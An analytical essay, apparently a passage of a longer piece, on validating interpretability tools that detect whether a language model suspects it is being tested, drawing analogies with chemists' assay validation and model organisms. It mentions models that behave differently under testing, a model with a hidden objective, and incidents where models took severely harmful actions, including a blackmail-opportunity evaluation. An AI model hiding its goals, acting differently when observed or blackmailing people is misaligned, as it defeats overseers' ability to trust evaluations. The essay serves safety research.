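If researchers could detect when a model suspects it is being tested, they could at least discard the affected results, but they can't look up what a model suspects. Psychologists have a similar problem with depression questionnaires. One of their solutions, which doesn't require knowing anyone's true level of depression, is a *known-groups check*. They give the questionnaire to people who are in treatment for depression and people who aren't, and see whether the first group scores higher.

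Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same approach with their autoencoder, although they don't call it that. They picked 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's replies in each transcript and had a language model judge whether the autoencoder's text for each token referred to a test. They counted a transcript as suspicious if at least one of the 50 texts did. When two of the researchers judged 186 of these texts by hand, they agreed with the language model on 97%.

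They then compared transcripts that should differ in how much they seem like tests:

- **Tests and ordinary use.** Among 50 ordinary programming conversations, 2 counted as suspicious (4%), and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.
- **Steering.** The researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction they had obtained from prompts announcing a test. The rate moved the expected way in all six evaluations.
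- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound like ordinary requests. An exam question about a chemical compound, for example, became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences could be chance.

If the rate hadn't changed, the researchers would have had good reason to distrust the tool. It did change, so the tool's output tracks something that accompanies suspicion, but that could be how the text looks. A question with answers from A to D resembles an exam, so the autoencoder's output might mention a test even if the model suspected nothing. The two programming conversations were probably errors of this kind, because they were about tests but weren't tests themselves.

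Rewriting the prompts can't rule this out, because it removes the exam format along with the reason for suspicion. Steering is a better test in this respect because the prompt stays the same. But the steering direction came from prompts about testing, so steering may have added the idea of a test to the activations without making the model suspect it was being tested.

A known-groups check also doesn't provide a scale. Suppose the autoencoder wrongly mentions a test at a share $p$ of tokens, and these errors are independent. The share of transcripts with at least one error is then

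$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

For $p$ = 1%, this is about 40%. With the same tool and model but ten tokens per transcript instead of fifty, it would be about 10%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The background rate is also uncertain, since 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

The autoencoder can also miss suspicion that the model openly expresses. In an evaluation that gives Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected suspicion. Some misses were likely because the fifty tokens examined were a small part of a reply with thousands. But the autoencoder's text showed no sign of suspicion even for tokens right next to where the model had written it. A low reading is therefore poor evidence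 that a model thinks the situation is real.

Researchers could run a similar check on the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic already has versions of the transcript with added signs that the systems were real, and others with added signs that they were fake. The 19% figure would be more convincing if the autoencoder's text described the environment as real more often for the first set, even where the model's written reasoning was the same.

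### A new matrix with every release

Laboratories validate a method separately for each matrix. Similarly, a tool that works on one Claude model may fail on the next. The incidents involved four models that Anthropic had trained months apart and in different ways, which made it hard to draw general conclusions. In the simulated exercise, Claude Sonnet 5 took severely harmful actions in 12% of runs, about a seventh of the rate for Mythos 5.

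Researchers also have to rebuild a natural-language autoencoder for each model, since it starts as copies of that model. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the main part of the training took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. They report that an autoencoder transfers well between versions of the same model, though they haven't studied this carefully. The choice of layer can also matter a great deal. On the model with the hidden objective, the output of an autoencoder for a later layer never mentioned reward models.

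The tool is also slow, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so researchers could use it on only parts of them.

Outsiders can plant behaviours in open models, but they usually can't retrain private frontier models. Their access has improved somewhat. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. METR's researchers received the same access to internal systems as employees, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026).

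An earlier arrangement was much more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, using only the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

More access lets outsiders check what a company has done, but they would still need its computing power and training software to make a spiked model. The company could make the model for them, as Anthropic did for its own test with overt saboteurs, and an outside organisation could choose the behaviours and keep the record of which ones were added. This obstacle is therefore more about cost and trust than science, and it looks like the easiest of the five to remove.

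### What chemists do without a clean sample

Everyone's blood contains the hormone cortisol, so a laboratory can't get natural human blood without it. In such cases, under ICH's guideline on testing methods for drug trials, a laboratory can measure the natural background and subtract it, use standard addition, or use a substitute for the matrix or the analyte.

A *surrogate matrix* is a material without cortisol, such as a salt solution or blood serum stripped of hormones with charcoal. The chemist adds known amounts of cortisol to it and uses the resulting measurements to draw the calibration line. With a *surrogate analyte*, the chemist keeps real blood and adds cortisol labelled with a heavier isotope, a form no patient has naturally. The labelled and ordinary forms must give nearly the same signal for the same amount, or the chemist has to correct for the difference.

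A surrogate is useful only if the method responds to it as it does to a real sample. To check this, chemists test for *parallelism*, for instance by diluting a real sample in steps and multiplying each result by its dilution factor. Suppose the results are 40 at twofold dilution, 23 at fourfold and 13.5 at eightfold. The corrected values are 80, 92 and 108, but they should all be the same. One possible cause is a protein in the blood that binds the hormone and releases more of it as the sample is diluted.

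The coefficient of variation of these three results is 15%, within the 30% that ICH allows for a dilution series. But the results rise at every step. ICH warns that a series can meet the limit and still show a trend, so a chemist should look at the order of the results as well as their spread.

No source applies these methods to language models, but most have at least a rough counterpart:

| Chemists' method | Nearest counterpart | What is missing |
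|---|---|---|
| Surrogate matrix | A smaller open model, or an earlier version of the same model | Evidence that the tool responds the same way in both |
| Surrogate analyte | A harmless secret planted in the frontier model | A way to compare its signal with that of a harmful one |
| Parallelism test | Steering in small steps in both models | A unit of strength that means the same in both |
| Background subtraction | Subtracting the parent model's activations | A parent that is known not to have the behaviour |
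| Standard addition | Adding more of the behaviour and calculating back | A straight-line response |

The surrogate matrix is the most usable of these, and researchers already rely on it whenever they test a tool on an open model and then apply it to a private one. But they mostly leave out the parallelism test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have done half of it. They steered Opus 4.6 away from suspicion in steps, and the autoencoder's readings fell steadily in the three evaluations with enough suspicion to measure. The other half would be to repeat this in a smaller model. If the curve had a different shape, results from that model would be a poor guide to Opus.

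The crucial check on a surrogate analyte is to compare it with the natural substance. A chemist can do this for labelled cortisol by weighing out pure samples of labelled and ordinary cortisol and comparing their signals. A researcher can plant a secret word in a frontier model as a surrogate for harmful concealment, but has no natural case to compare it with.

### Whether better model organisms can close the gap

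Researchers who are optimistic about model organisms mainly hope that variety will help. If a tool finds hundreds of planted behaviours with different aims, in different models and after different kinds of training, its success is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one method. A large collection would also give researchers a score to improve, which interpretability has mostly lacked. They can also check that a sample is hard enough. If a language model given only the replies can't distinguish the planted model from a blank, a white-box tool that can must be adding something.

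Sceptics argue that the more natural a model's training is, the less researchers know about what it has learned, a trade-off that already limits the candidate reference materials. Many model organisms are also too weak to reason well about whether anyone is watching them, so a tool that works on them may fail on a more capable model that can. Once a collection of models becomes a standard, developers may raise their tools' scores on it without making the tools better at finding natural behaviour.

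Variety reduces one kind of error but not the other. Suppose a tool's success varies between planted behaviours with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that tools do better on planted behaviours than on natural ones by an average of $b$. With $n$ planted behaviours, the typical error in predicting the tool's average success on natural ones is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + b^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is 30 points and $b$ is 20, testing 14 behaviours, as AuditBench does, gives an error of about 21.5 points, and testing 1,000 reduces it only to about 20. ICH's rule on lots works better because the lots come from the same kind of people as the patients, whereas planted behaviours come from researchers' ideas and training methods. Nobody knows how large $b$ is or whether it is positive.

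The optimists can reply that $b$ should shrink as the samples improve, and that researchers now have real incidents to copy. Anthropic has made simulated versions of the incidents a standard part of pre-release testing, and it thinks current training methods can probably fix the specific faults the incidents revealed. But these simulations reproduce failures that have already happened. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain and says future models may act in ways too sophisticated to simulate.

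The two sides could settle part of their disagreement by making predictions. Researchers would rank several tools by their success on model organisms, then wait for a new incident and see whether the same tools did best at identifying its cause, as judged by edits to the transcript. One incident would prove little, but if the rankings agreed over ten or twenty, tests on model organisms would deserve much more trust. Anthropic's assessment covers only seven runs, four of which were attempts at the same exercise by the same model.
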